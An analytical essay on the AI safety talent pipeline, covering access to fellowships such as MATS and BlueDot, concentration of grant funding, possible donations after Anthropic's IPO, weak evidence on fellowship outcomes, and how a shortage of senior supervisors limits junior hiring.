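Location and immigration rules exclude some people before anyone looks at their work. CBAI's *Apply Now* requires applicants for a spring research fellowship to already have permission to work in the United States. Many other programmes expect fellows to spend two or three months in London, Cambridge or Berkeley. Policy training can be even more restrictive, because some of the government jobs it leads to are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance. A commenter on *Talent Constraints* complained that most opportunities are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people.

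Applicants' finances matter most before a fellowship begins. MATS pays its fellows' living costs, so they don't need savings to get through the summer. But applicants with research experience have an advantage, and many of the part-time programmes where newcomers could get it are unpaid. A student with free evenings can take one of these programmes and apply again the following year. Someone with children and a full-time job may be just as able, but will find it harder to build the same record.

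### Which research gets the places

Most places at MATS go to people interested in experiments. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and six compute infrastructure (applicants could choose more than one). About 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy. Empirical places may also be worth the most to the fellows, since many of the skills are useful in capabilities work.

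Mentors largely determine the topics, and they have to compete too. MATS consults experts with a range of views on which research directions should get places. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have 80 places. By winter 2026 it was accepting only 27% of would-be mentors. So experienced researchers were willing to supervise far more fellows than MATS could take, though some of them may not have been good enough mentors.

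Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) sorts the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp into research themes. One theme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. Garg had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet by senior researchers on where to train newcomers. The number of projects can differ a lot from the number of places, though, because one stream may take several fellows and another only one.

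The mix is starting to broaden. MATS added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations in autumn 2026, and its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027. The founding track is for people who want to start or run AI safety organisations, whom research fellowships have mostly screened out.

### Competition for grants

Fellowship programmes apply for money much as fellows apply for places, but one donor, Coefficient Giving, makes most of the funding decisions. A programme it turns down will struggle to find a similar sum elsewhere.

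There are also very few people to assess proposals. *Talent Constraints* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to give away about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI that year. Even if all 30 to 60 people worked only on distributing that money, each would have to handle $17 million to $33 million.

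Coefficient Giving argued that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. It made this argument while advertising jobs, so it had a reason to make them sound important, but its recent history supports the argument. Its technical AI safety team tripled in a year, while the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. This suggests a shortage of staff more than of projects, although outsiders can't easily check whether the additional grants were as good as the earlier ones.

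A commenter on the advertisement found this hard to reconcile with the needs of existing groups. He named five organisations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could absorb another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving replied that some good groups want money from other donors, some could put more money to good use but not good enough to meet its standard, and some are waiting for its staff to have time to assess them. So a funding gap doesn't always mean that the funder lacks money or doubts the work.

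Hiring more grantmakers isn't simple either. Coefficient Giving takes some people straight from university, but it can manage only so many of them before it needs more experienced staff. Supervision capacity therefore limits hiring at donors as well as at the organisations they fund.

The shortage affects who gets the money. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. This may well produce better projects, but it favours people the staff already know or can easily find. Renewing a grant also takes far less staff time per dollar than creating a new organisation. An established fellowship that wants to double in size therefore has an advantage over an untested one, even if the untested one would reach people the others miss.

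### Money from Anthropic's staff

The largest new source of money is likely to be Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They were priced at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion before the price fell, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) put the same pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion.

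Little of this money is available yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about May 2027, to sell the rest. The founders may have to wait a year. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, which gives employees a reason to donate once they can.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, the share price could fall, and many of the staff also care about global health or animal welfare. But if even 5% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $560 million a year, more than the estimated $400 million Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

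The hope is that new donors will make different choices. A fellowship for experienced managers, or one based in India, might appeal to an Anthropic engineer even if Coefficient Giving had turned it down. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. But people with demanding jobs and sudden wealth often need advice, and Transformer expects Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy to provide much of it. If they do, there will be more donors, but mostly the same people will make the decisions. The existing money also has ties to Anthropic, since Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it.

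Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, raises two concerns about influence. Independent evaluators of Anthropic's models could come to depend on people whose wealth rises and falls with the company's share price. And even without pressure from donors, groups that share Anthropic's general outlook may find it easier to raise money than groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from the big AI companies.

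A training programme has less need to look independent than an evaluator does, but it has more ties to the company. MATS already gets mentors from Anthropic. If it also relied on donations from Anthropic's staff, the same group of people would be suggesting research projects, supervising the fellows and helping to pay for them. The fellows might get excellent training, but it would be harder to tell whether a popular research topic was given places on merit or because it suited Anthropic.

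## What training changes in people's careers

Most people who finish an AI safety fellowship seem to go on to work in AI safety, but it is much less clear how many would have done so anyway. If 80% of fellows end up in safety work and 70% would have without the fellowship, it made the difference for only one fellow in ten. Programmes publish a fair amount about where their alumni work, but almost nothing about where they would be working otherwise.

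*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and SPAR. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claim, and only one gave the full cost per success. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes.

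### Where the alumni are now

MATS published a 46% response rate for its 2024 alumni survey, which 72 people answered. Of those 72, 78% reported working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). These figures imply that about 157 alumni received the survey and 56 reported working on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36%, if everyone who didn't respond had left alignment, and 90%, if they were all still in it. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%.

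A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 responses. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The text and table in its write-up also disagree about the share working at AI safety organisations. The text gives 50% to a little over 80%, depending on the cohort, while the table gives 83% or more for every cohort. The table's "frontier lab" column does not show how many alumni the developers hired. For one group of 18, the table lists 100% at a frontier lab and 94% at an AI safety organisation, so nearly everyone appears in both columns.

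All ten respondents from the fifth round had published something since finishing MATS, compared with 12 of the 33 from the eighth. The newer alumni had had much less time to publish, so the gap isn't a sign that MATS was getting worse.

The group of alumni behind the headline percentage also changes between announcements. In one recruitment post, MATS claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its summer 2026 post, it claimed about 80% of alumni, with no cut-off date. Its website currently gives 75% for those who finished before 2026. These differences are small, but a cut-off date can exclude recent fellows who are still looking for work.

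Christopher Clay looked fellows up instead of surveying them, so his data don't depend on who chose to respond. His dataset covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one beforehand and 11% did one afterwards. The dataset is less useful for measuring how many fellows work in AI safety, because Clay made a quick first estimate without a formal definition of safety work.

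At MATS, 15% of fellows had already done another fellowship and only 7% did one later. At ERA, 10% had done one before and 20% did one after, so ERA seems to prepare people for other programmes as well as for jobs. Doing two fellowships isn't necessarily wasteful, since some people may need six months to change careers instead of three. But if someone does ERA, then GovAI, and then gets a job, both programmes can count that job as a success. Adding up the programmes' successes would then count that person twice, and the cost of training them would include both fellowships.

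### What alumni say helped them

In its 2025 survey, MATS also asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24, a mentor's reference 21, and individual support from staff 13. MATS says in its commentary that alumni mentioned skills less often than connections, but its counts show the reverse.

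A stronger CV and a mentor's reference got 51 mentions in total. Both help fellows get jobs, partly by putting them ahead of other applicants. If a fellow gets a post because her CV now includes MATS, and another applicant would have done the job just as well, she gains but safety work doesn't. If she has become a better researcher, the work is more likely to improve.

CVs and references still have some value to the field. An evaluator with hundreds of applicants can save time, and may make fewer bad hires, by relying on the selection MATS and its mentors have already done. Donors paid for that selection, so employers get it free. When a reader of the audit asked whether such savings should count as impact, Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is a real service to employers, even if everyone a programme places would have found a job anyway.

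People are also unreliable judges of what would have happened to them otherwise. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (The share working on alignment is also 78%, by coincidence.) MATS combined the two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many people chose the weaker "possibly". Some respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

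The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would mostly have found their own way into the field. But they might have wanted the mentoring badly enough to live on savings, in which case MATS could still have changed their careers a great deal. Either way, the stipend didn't affect whether they attended, so it benefited only them.

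Some programmes publish only individual success stories. ERA has had more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* has 12 testimonials and names 27 alumni at organisations such as UK AISI and Apollo Research, but gives no placement rate. One former fellow thinks they very likely wouldn't have their current job without ERA. Most of the others describe faster progress, useful contacts or better research skills.

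### What people in the field credit

In 2020, the largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), ran a broader survey about everything that had led people into this kind of work. It invited 242 people, many of whom worked on risks from AI, while others worked on biosecurity or were still deciding what to work on. They received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 of them completed it.

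About 90% of the people invited to take the survey responded, so the main problem was who got an invitation. Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose people whose careers they considered especially promising. As a result, the survey reached few people who had tried the same courses and events and then given up. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

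When asked about the few biggest influences, respondents gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, about 30% to specific people, 15% to writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums. A few individuals had as much influence as whole organisations, just by giving advice or making introductions. Projects differed in influence much less than Rose had thought they might. Rose had considered it plausible that a handful would be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest.

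Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023. Respondents had no list to choose from, and 60% named a programme or organisation funded by its team among their four main influences. They most often named university groups (25%), followed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.) MATS was still new, and only six of 329 people named it. The survey is therefore much better evidence for university groups and careers advice than for fellowships.

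Coefficient Giving's staff infer large effects from these answers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that funds such programmes, combines the surveys with personal accounts. It also argues that if you spend a short time persuading an equally able friend to make a career in AI safety, and then pursue that career yourself, the field gets nearly twice as much work as it would have got from you alone. This is right if the friend wouldn't have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey in arguing that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without active recruitment and training. 80,000 Hours has an interest in that conclusion because it is one of the organisations that respondents credited most.

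A survey of people who succeeded can't show whether training changed their careers, however carefully they answer. Suppose 1,000 students are interested in AI safety, half of them join a university group, and 50 from each half end up in the field. The group has made no difference to how many enter the field. But half of the 100 people working in the field were members, and many of them will sincerely name the group as a major influence, because it is where they met their friends and first heard the arguments. To detect the lack of effect, someone would have to find the 900 students who did something else.

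These answers are still some evidence of the programmes' influence. People named influences in their own words, and some described a conversation or event after which they changed their plans. The programmes probably changed some careers, but the surveys can't distinguish those careers from the ones that would have gone the same way anyway.

### BlueDot's before-and-after count

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is one of the more careful outcome studies. It covers the 342 people, out of 450 applicants, whom BlueDot admitted to a course in 2022. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. It then searched for all 342 online and sent them a survey in January 2024. By then, 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

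BlueDot attributed only part of the increase to the course. Of the 105 people, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, so BlueDot claimed only to have got them into useful roles sooner and made them better at the work. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else without the course.

The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. £7,500 is a better estimate of the cost of changing a career, and it would still be very cheap. But many of the 20 may also have done a fellowship afterwards, and the £440 doesn't include the cost of the fellowship.

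Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety without BlueDot, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. BlueDot also says it often didn't know who was attending sessions that year, so the 342 include some people who may have done very little of the course. BlueDot could have checked whether people would have moved into AI safety anyway by looking up the 108 applicants it didn't admit. If 20% of them had also done so by 2024, the course would look much less important than if only 2% had.

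Since then, BlueDot Impact's claims have become larger and vaguer. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said that about 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates were in high-impact jobs, including some in biosecurity. It now claims on its website that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term there or explain how it got the figure. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be at least 2,500 people, over twice the September 2025 estimate for the whole AI safety field. Yet on its technical course page, BlueDot puts the number working on making AI go well in the hundreds. The 25% may apply only to recent graduates, or "impactful roles" may include many jobs outside AI safety.

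Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, had an AI agent search for former participants in full-time AI safety roles, and its staff then checked each one. It found about 80, which it calls a conservative estimate. It attributes a large fraction of these mainly to its own work, partly because many had been in no other AI safety programme. But someone who joined only SPAR might well have joined a different programme if SPAR hadn't existed. Kairos also doesn't say how many participants the 80 came from. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years.

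### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

A better test would compare applicants just above the admission line with those just below it. Selection is imprecise, so the people on either side of the line should be about equally able and equally keen. If their careers later diverge, the fellowship is the most likely reason. Thomas-Walters proposes a version called a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots each applicant's score against a later outcome, such as being in full-time safety work 18 months after the decision, and measures how far the outcome jumps at the admission line:

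Effect at the line = share in safety work just above it − share in safety work just below it

The programmes already have the scores, and public profiles show where most people work. Researchers in other fields have made this kind of comparison, as Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt did for early-career research grants in 2018. No AI safety fellowship appears to have published one. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to release an assessment with a response rate and full costs. The assessment had no comparison group, though ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

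MATS's summer 2026 round had 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. A comparison of how many people in each group later worked in AI safety would easily detect a gap as large as 80% for those with offers versus 50% for those on the waiting list, but would often miss a true gap of less than about 20 percentage points. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time, so it would have to pool its results with those of other programmes.

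Many people who narrowly miss a place at MATS go to Astra or LASR Labs instead, so comparing them with MATS fellows would show how much better MATS is than another fellowship, rather than what a fellowship does for someone who would otherwise have none.

Displacement can make a comparison between fellows and rejected applicants overstate a fellowship's effect. If Priya gets the last fellowship place and then the only job, and Tom gets neither, the fellowship appears to have added a researcher, but one of them would have got the job without it.

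Some people who run programmes think the test would miss what matters most. An ML4Good organiser wrote in a comment on the audit that a cohort of 15 is mainly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Applicants of that quality are rarely near the admission cutoff. Thomas-Walters, replying to another reader with a similar worry, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without the programme. Both points seem right. The test would be most useful for deciding whether to take 70 fellows instead of 60, and less useful for deciding whether a programme should exist.

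MATS objected to a different proposal, to admit people at random from among its best applicants. It said that its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that it can't accept a weaker cohort when AI is advancing so quickly, and that its most important results take six to 18 months to appear. These objections don't rule out looking up past applicants, which takes no mentor time and can start with people who applied years ago.

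Better evidence may exist in private. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has investigated the program's impact in detail several times but has not published any of the results, so other donors and prospective applicants can't use them.

### The cost of one added researcher

Donors can at least work out what they would have to believe for a programme to be a good buy. Let c be the cost of training one fellow. Let p1 be the share of fellows who end up in safety work, and p0 the share who would have ended up there without the programme. D is displacement, here the fraction of the newcomers who only take the place of someone else. Then:

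Cost per added researcher = c / [(p1 − p0) × (1 − D)]

Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows at $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. If 80 end up in safety work but 50 would have done so anyway, the programme brings in 30 people at about $167,000 each. If half of those 30 displace someone equally good who then leaves the field, the field gains only 15 people, at about $333,000 each.

These inputs are assumptions, not measurements. A cost of $50,000 is plausible for 12 weeks at MATS, once housing and staff are added to the stipend and computing budget. It is far too low for a fellow who stays on for six months, at about $120,000. The table keeps p1 at 0.8 and changes the rest:

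| Cost per fellow | In safety work anyway (p0) | Cost per added researcher, no displacement | Cost per added researcher, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.2 | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.5 | $167,000 | $333,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.7 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $120,000 | 0.5 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The placement rates that programmes advertise are estimates of p1, which is of little use on its own. If a programme becomes more selective and admits people who already have papers and references, p1 might rise from 0.8 to 0.95 while p0 rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Its placement rate would look better, but each added researcher would cost $500,000 instead of $167,000. MATS says it picks the strongest applicants, so it may have this problem.

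At $167,000 per person, Kairos's $50 million would have to add about 300 people to the field. That is a demanding target, because technical safety work has been growing by about 130 posts a year. But some of the money will go to starting new organisations, which could create posts as well as fill them.

The formula omits the benefit of getting people into the field sooner, which MATS describes as its main goal. If a $50,000 fellowship gets someone into a safety job six months earlier, it buys half a year of extra work at a rate of $100,000 a year. That could be a reasonable price even if p1 and p0 were equal. But displacement applies here too, because the earlier start adds nothing if someone else would have done the job in the meantime.

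Writing as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, Hazell (2025) argued in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that a good fellowship can change a career for a modest sum. He largely credits a three-month programme with his own start. His argument depends on employers struggling to find qualified people, which would make D low. But a reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* described organisations choosing from 300 to 500 applicants for a post, which would make D high, at least for posts of that kind.

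Asking employers would be the most direct way to measure D. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The closest evidence the audit found comes from 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering, but this count doesn't show how good the next candidate was.

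D can also be negative, when a fellow creates jobs for other people. Marius Hobbhahn, who started the evaluator Apollo Research after attending MATS, has said that Apollo wouldn't exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group with MATS alumni among its founders, thought that its line of research would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. If Hobbhahn is right, one fellow accounts for all of Apollo's jobs, and an average over a few hundred alumni could depend heavily on whether he was in the sample.

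## Why employers report shortages while trained applicants go without jobs

How much displacement training causes depends on whether employers lack suitable candidates or have plenty to choose from. AI safety employers and applicants describe both situations. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) urged listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to move into AI safety because many organisations there can't grow as fast as they need to when they "can't find the right people". Rodriguez also warned that people might apply and hear nothing back.

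Employers mostly lack experienced people, while training programmes mostly produce beginners. Beginners need guidance from experienced colleagues, so the shortage of experienced staff also keeps beginners from being hired.

### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its main finding was that technical organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls, so even organisations with money to spend tend to hire people who need little guidance.

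A weak recruit takes up time that a senior researcher could have given to someone better, so employers rely mainly on having worked with a candidate themselves or on the word of someone they trust. They give this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They largely discount ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS chose which organisations to interview, held fewer interviews about governance, and published overall impressions without counting how many people held each view. It also runs fellowships, so it benefits from the conclusion that they are crucial to hiring. Its finding that supervisors are scarce is easier to believe because it is less convenient for an organisation that trains juniors.

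More than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications told BlueDot they wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks from AI. Applicants' experience could come from another field, and a few impressive projects could make up for a short career. The managers' organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so some of the shortage may disappear if they paid more.

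The 38 leaders in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) were more encouraging. Several thought a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be ready for a job. But they excluded technical research, the main subject of the MATS interviews, so the two sets of answers conflict less than they seem to. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many leaders gave each answer, and it wrote the summary for a newsletter that encourages people to apply.

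Few advertised jobs seem open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while about 32 (46%) had explicitly senior titles such as director or chief of staff. Most of the other titles gave no sign of seniority, so the share open to beginners could be well above 6%. Only 11 advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

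Counting vacancies on a single day also exaggerates the share that are slow to fill. Suppose an employer advertises one senior and one junior post every month, and takes six months to fill each senior post but one month to fill each junior post. On a typical day it has six senior vacancies and one junior, though it hires equal numbers of both. However, AIS Hiring Snapshot notes that employers fill many posts through their networks without advertising, which makes it harder for beginners to enter the field.

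These sources probably draw on some of the same employers, since the field has a limited number of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the published information comes from a few organisations, especially MATS. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each drew on different people.

### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

Let P be the number of vacant junior posts with funding, and C the number of suitable candidates. S is the number of senior staff, k is the number of juniors each of them can guide well, and J is the number of juniors already employed. The number of juniors that organisations can hire, H, is at most:

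H = min(P, C, S × k − J)

In a hypothetical field, 300 senior researchers can each guide two juniors, or 600 in total. They already have 450, so there is room for 150 more. If there are 200 funded vacancies and 400 suitable candidates, organisations can hire only 150 of them, leaving 50 posts empty and 250 suitable candidates without jobs.

An employer with one of the 50 unfilled posts has good reason to readvertise it for someone who needs no supervision, which would produce advertisements like those in the June snapshot.

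| Change to the example | Room for new juniors | Juniors hired | Suitable candidates without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| 100 more trained juniors | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| 100 more funded posts | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| 50 more supervisors | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 more supervisors and 50 more posts | 250 | 250 | 150 |

In this example, training another 100 juniors adds nobody to the workforce, because any of them who gets a job displaces another suitable person. Employers gain a little because they can pick the best 150 from 500 candidates instead of 400. Another 50 supervisors would make room for 100 more juniors, but the funded posts would run out after 50 of them were hired. Donors would also have to pay for more posts for all 100 to get jobs.

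The result depends heavily on k. MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, but universities allow many more students per supervisor. The University of Southampton's *Supervisory Loading* limits each member of staff to six full-time research students, or the equivalent in part-time students. The University of Cambridge's *Degree Committee policy* normally allows eight in chemistry, and often more where the department can support them. If each of the 300 seniors in the example could guide six juniors, they would have room for another 1,350, and supervision would no longer be the limit.

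A doctoral student has years to become independent, while a small nonprofit may need useful work within months, so a k of two juniors per senior researcher could still be realistic for AI safety. But k also depends on how an organisation arranges its work. If research managers like those at MATS raised k from 2 to 2.5, that would make room for 150 more juniors, the same number as adding 75 senior researchers. Research managers are also hard to find, although *Talent Constraints* notes that they needn't be great researchers.

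Better training could help in a similar way. If graduates needed only half the usual guidance, the 150 free places would be enough for 300 of them, and organisations could fill all 200 posts. But these graduates are hard to identify. Employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

Not every organisation lacks supervisors. MATS turns away most of the people who offer to be mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, put annual growth at 50% for mentor applications and 25% for the number of researchers working in the field. At those rates, the number of mentor applications per researcher would double in about four years. Some applicants may be poor supervisors, and mentoring for an hour a week over 12 weeks is much less work than managing an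 employee. Still, some experienced people seem to have time for a junior but no money to employ one, so more funded posts would help them.

Some larger organisations also told MATS that they had the capacity to grow, but that internal limits on staff numbers prevented it. Spare supervision at one employer doesn't help another. Suppose one employer has two posts and can supervise ten juniors, while another has ten posts and can supervise two. Together they have 12 posts and can supervise 12 juniors, but each can hire only two. Applying the formula to the whole field therefore overestimates hiring.

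New supervisors are hard to find, and hiring one from another safety organisation doesn't increase the number in the field. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, whose author had recently started one, proposes new organisations to employ people whom existing ones grow too slowly to absorb. New organisations can add posts, but they add supervision only if their founders weren't already supervising elsewhere.

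Employers can also recruit senior people from other fields. Anthropic (2026) advertised a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, with no background in machine learning required. It pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Each resident gets a mentor at Anthropic, so the residency initially takes up supervisors' time. It could later increase the supply of supervisors if residents stay in the field and take on juniors.

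### Who gains and who loses

Experienced researchers gain most from this situation, as the economic theory predicts, and those who mentor fellows also gain influence. If a mentor's reference largely decides whether a fellow gets a job, the fellow has a strong reason to choose work the mentor likes and avoid disagreements.

Employers filling junior posts gain a wide choice of candidates. Some told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. Others wanted to observe candidates for longer. A donor who funded the short trials would mostly be paying for recruitment.

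Employers may also turn down too many beginners because the first employer to hire a beginner pays to find out how good that person is. As with general training, the worker can then take the benefit to another employer.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this idea on an online freelance marketplace. Pallais randomly hired 952 of 3,767 people who had applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs and asked for $3 an hour or less. Some of those hired then received a detailed public evaluation and others a brief one. Being hired and receiving the more detailed evaluation each substantially improved people's later employment. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

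Fellowships give beginners in AI safety a similar first chance, at donors' expense. Employers suggested to MATS that mentors also give each fellow a standard evaluation of research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Pallais's results suggest that this would help many fellows, but she studied data entry, which needs very little supervision. Where supervision limits hiring, better evaluations may help employers choose better people, but employers won't hire more people unless the evaluations also identify those who need less guidance.

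The applicants who miss out are mostly career changers and juniors with no trusted person to recommend them. *AI safety is maturing* (2026) draws on seven interviews and one written reply from people who run AI safety organisations, mainly in governance and field-building. Its authors were trying to enter the field themselves, which may have made them quicker to see barriers. Almost all respondents indicated that personal connections were the most common way into operations and management jobs.

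Hiring managers who had spent most of their careers in AI safety found it hard to judge experience in consulting, government or industry. They also disagreed about whether to put commitment to the mission or professional skill first, so a candidate could impress one organisation and fail at the first stage of another. Newcomers who didn't know the field's vocabulary could also seem less committed than they were.

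*AI safety is maturing* describes an organisation that hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A commenter doubted that most people could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring. If many could, employers would be rejecting people who would need little supervision, and would be causing part of the shortage themselves.

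Another small research organisation didn't see hiring as one of its main problems, and had filled its most recent operations vacancy through a referral. Referrals can work well for an employer but leave outsiders with no vacancy to apply for.

Still, employers have a reason to trust people they know. In a reply to Kidd, one critic argued that a larger field attracts more people who learn to pass its selection tests without being good at the work, which makes every test less informative, including those used for grants. Kidd answered that MATS had become more selective every year and hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who have learned to pass a test can get in even if the standards stay high.

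Publishing work is one way for people without contacts to enter the field, and 80,000 Hours found strong support for it among the leaders it surveyed. Rodriguez describes a colleague who built a website that matched people with AI safety jobs. The project got him noticed, but 80,000 Hours still hired him through a recommendation, from someone who had seen the site. Building such a project also takes free time, and career advisers at 80,000 Hours find that many people drop out once they see how much work a move into AI safety involves.

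### Researchers and everyone else

Beginners may also be training for the wrong jobs. Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that the hardest people to find are programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders, communications specialists and others outside research. They report, from their own experience and other organisations' accounts, that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five meet the main requirements.

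By one count, there were about 20 research fellowships and only seven for other kinds of work. The same source estimated that the research fellowships would train roughly seven or eight times as many people in 2026. A would-be researcher can collect evidence of ability at each stage of the pipeline, but someone who wants to run programmes has few chances to do so, and employers won't give them important work until they have proved themselves.

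Kairos and Constellation were launching a programme for such people when they wrote this. They also claim that a few hundred people do non-research work, compared with a few thousand researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. Although that count leaves out many academics and classes policy researchers as non-technical, it still suggests a smaller imbalance.

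The number of qualified applicants also depends on what employers require. Kairos and Constellation think organisations can usually hire accountants, lawyers and human resources staff without experience in AI safety. For programme managers, they want competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of the field. According to *Talent Constraints*, employers often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who care less about the mission. An employer could reduce its shortage by hiring experienced managers and teaching them about AI safety, if they can learn what they need in weeks.

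In policy work, by contrast, people interviewed by MATS said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought candidates needed placements in government, because people can't learn to build relationships or judge political timing by reading. 80,000 Hours also lists policy experience among the hardest things to find, along with fluent Mandarin and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI. A three-month research project would do little to provide any of these.

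Job advertisements give a more favourable picture of research training. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research was the most common skill, needed in 43% of posts, compared with 24% for policy and between 15% and 19% for operations. Nearly half of the posts in policy and software engineering also called for research skills.

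On these figures, employers advertise two to three times as many posts needing research skills as posts needing operations skills. The comparison is rough, because one post can need both, but training seems to lean further towards research than the job market does. The mismatch is clearest among the 349 leadership posts, of which 52% called for management skills and only 9% for research. Almost half of the posts at AI developers involved information security, which few AI safety programmes teach.

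These figures don't show which jobs are hard to fill, since a vacancy that closes in a week counts the same as one that stays open for a year. Operations jobs could well be the hardest to fill even if research jobs are the most common. The job board also misses many jobs that organisations fill privately, and Zurek expects senior jobs to be especially underrepresented.

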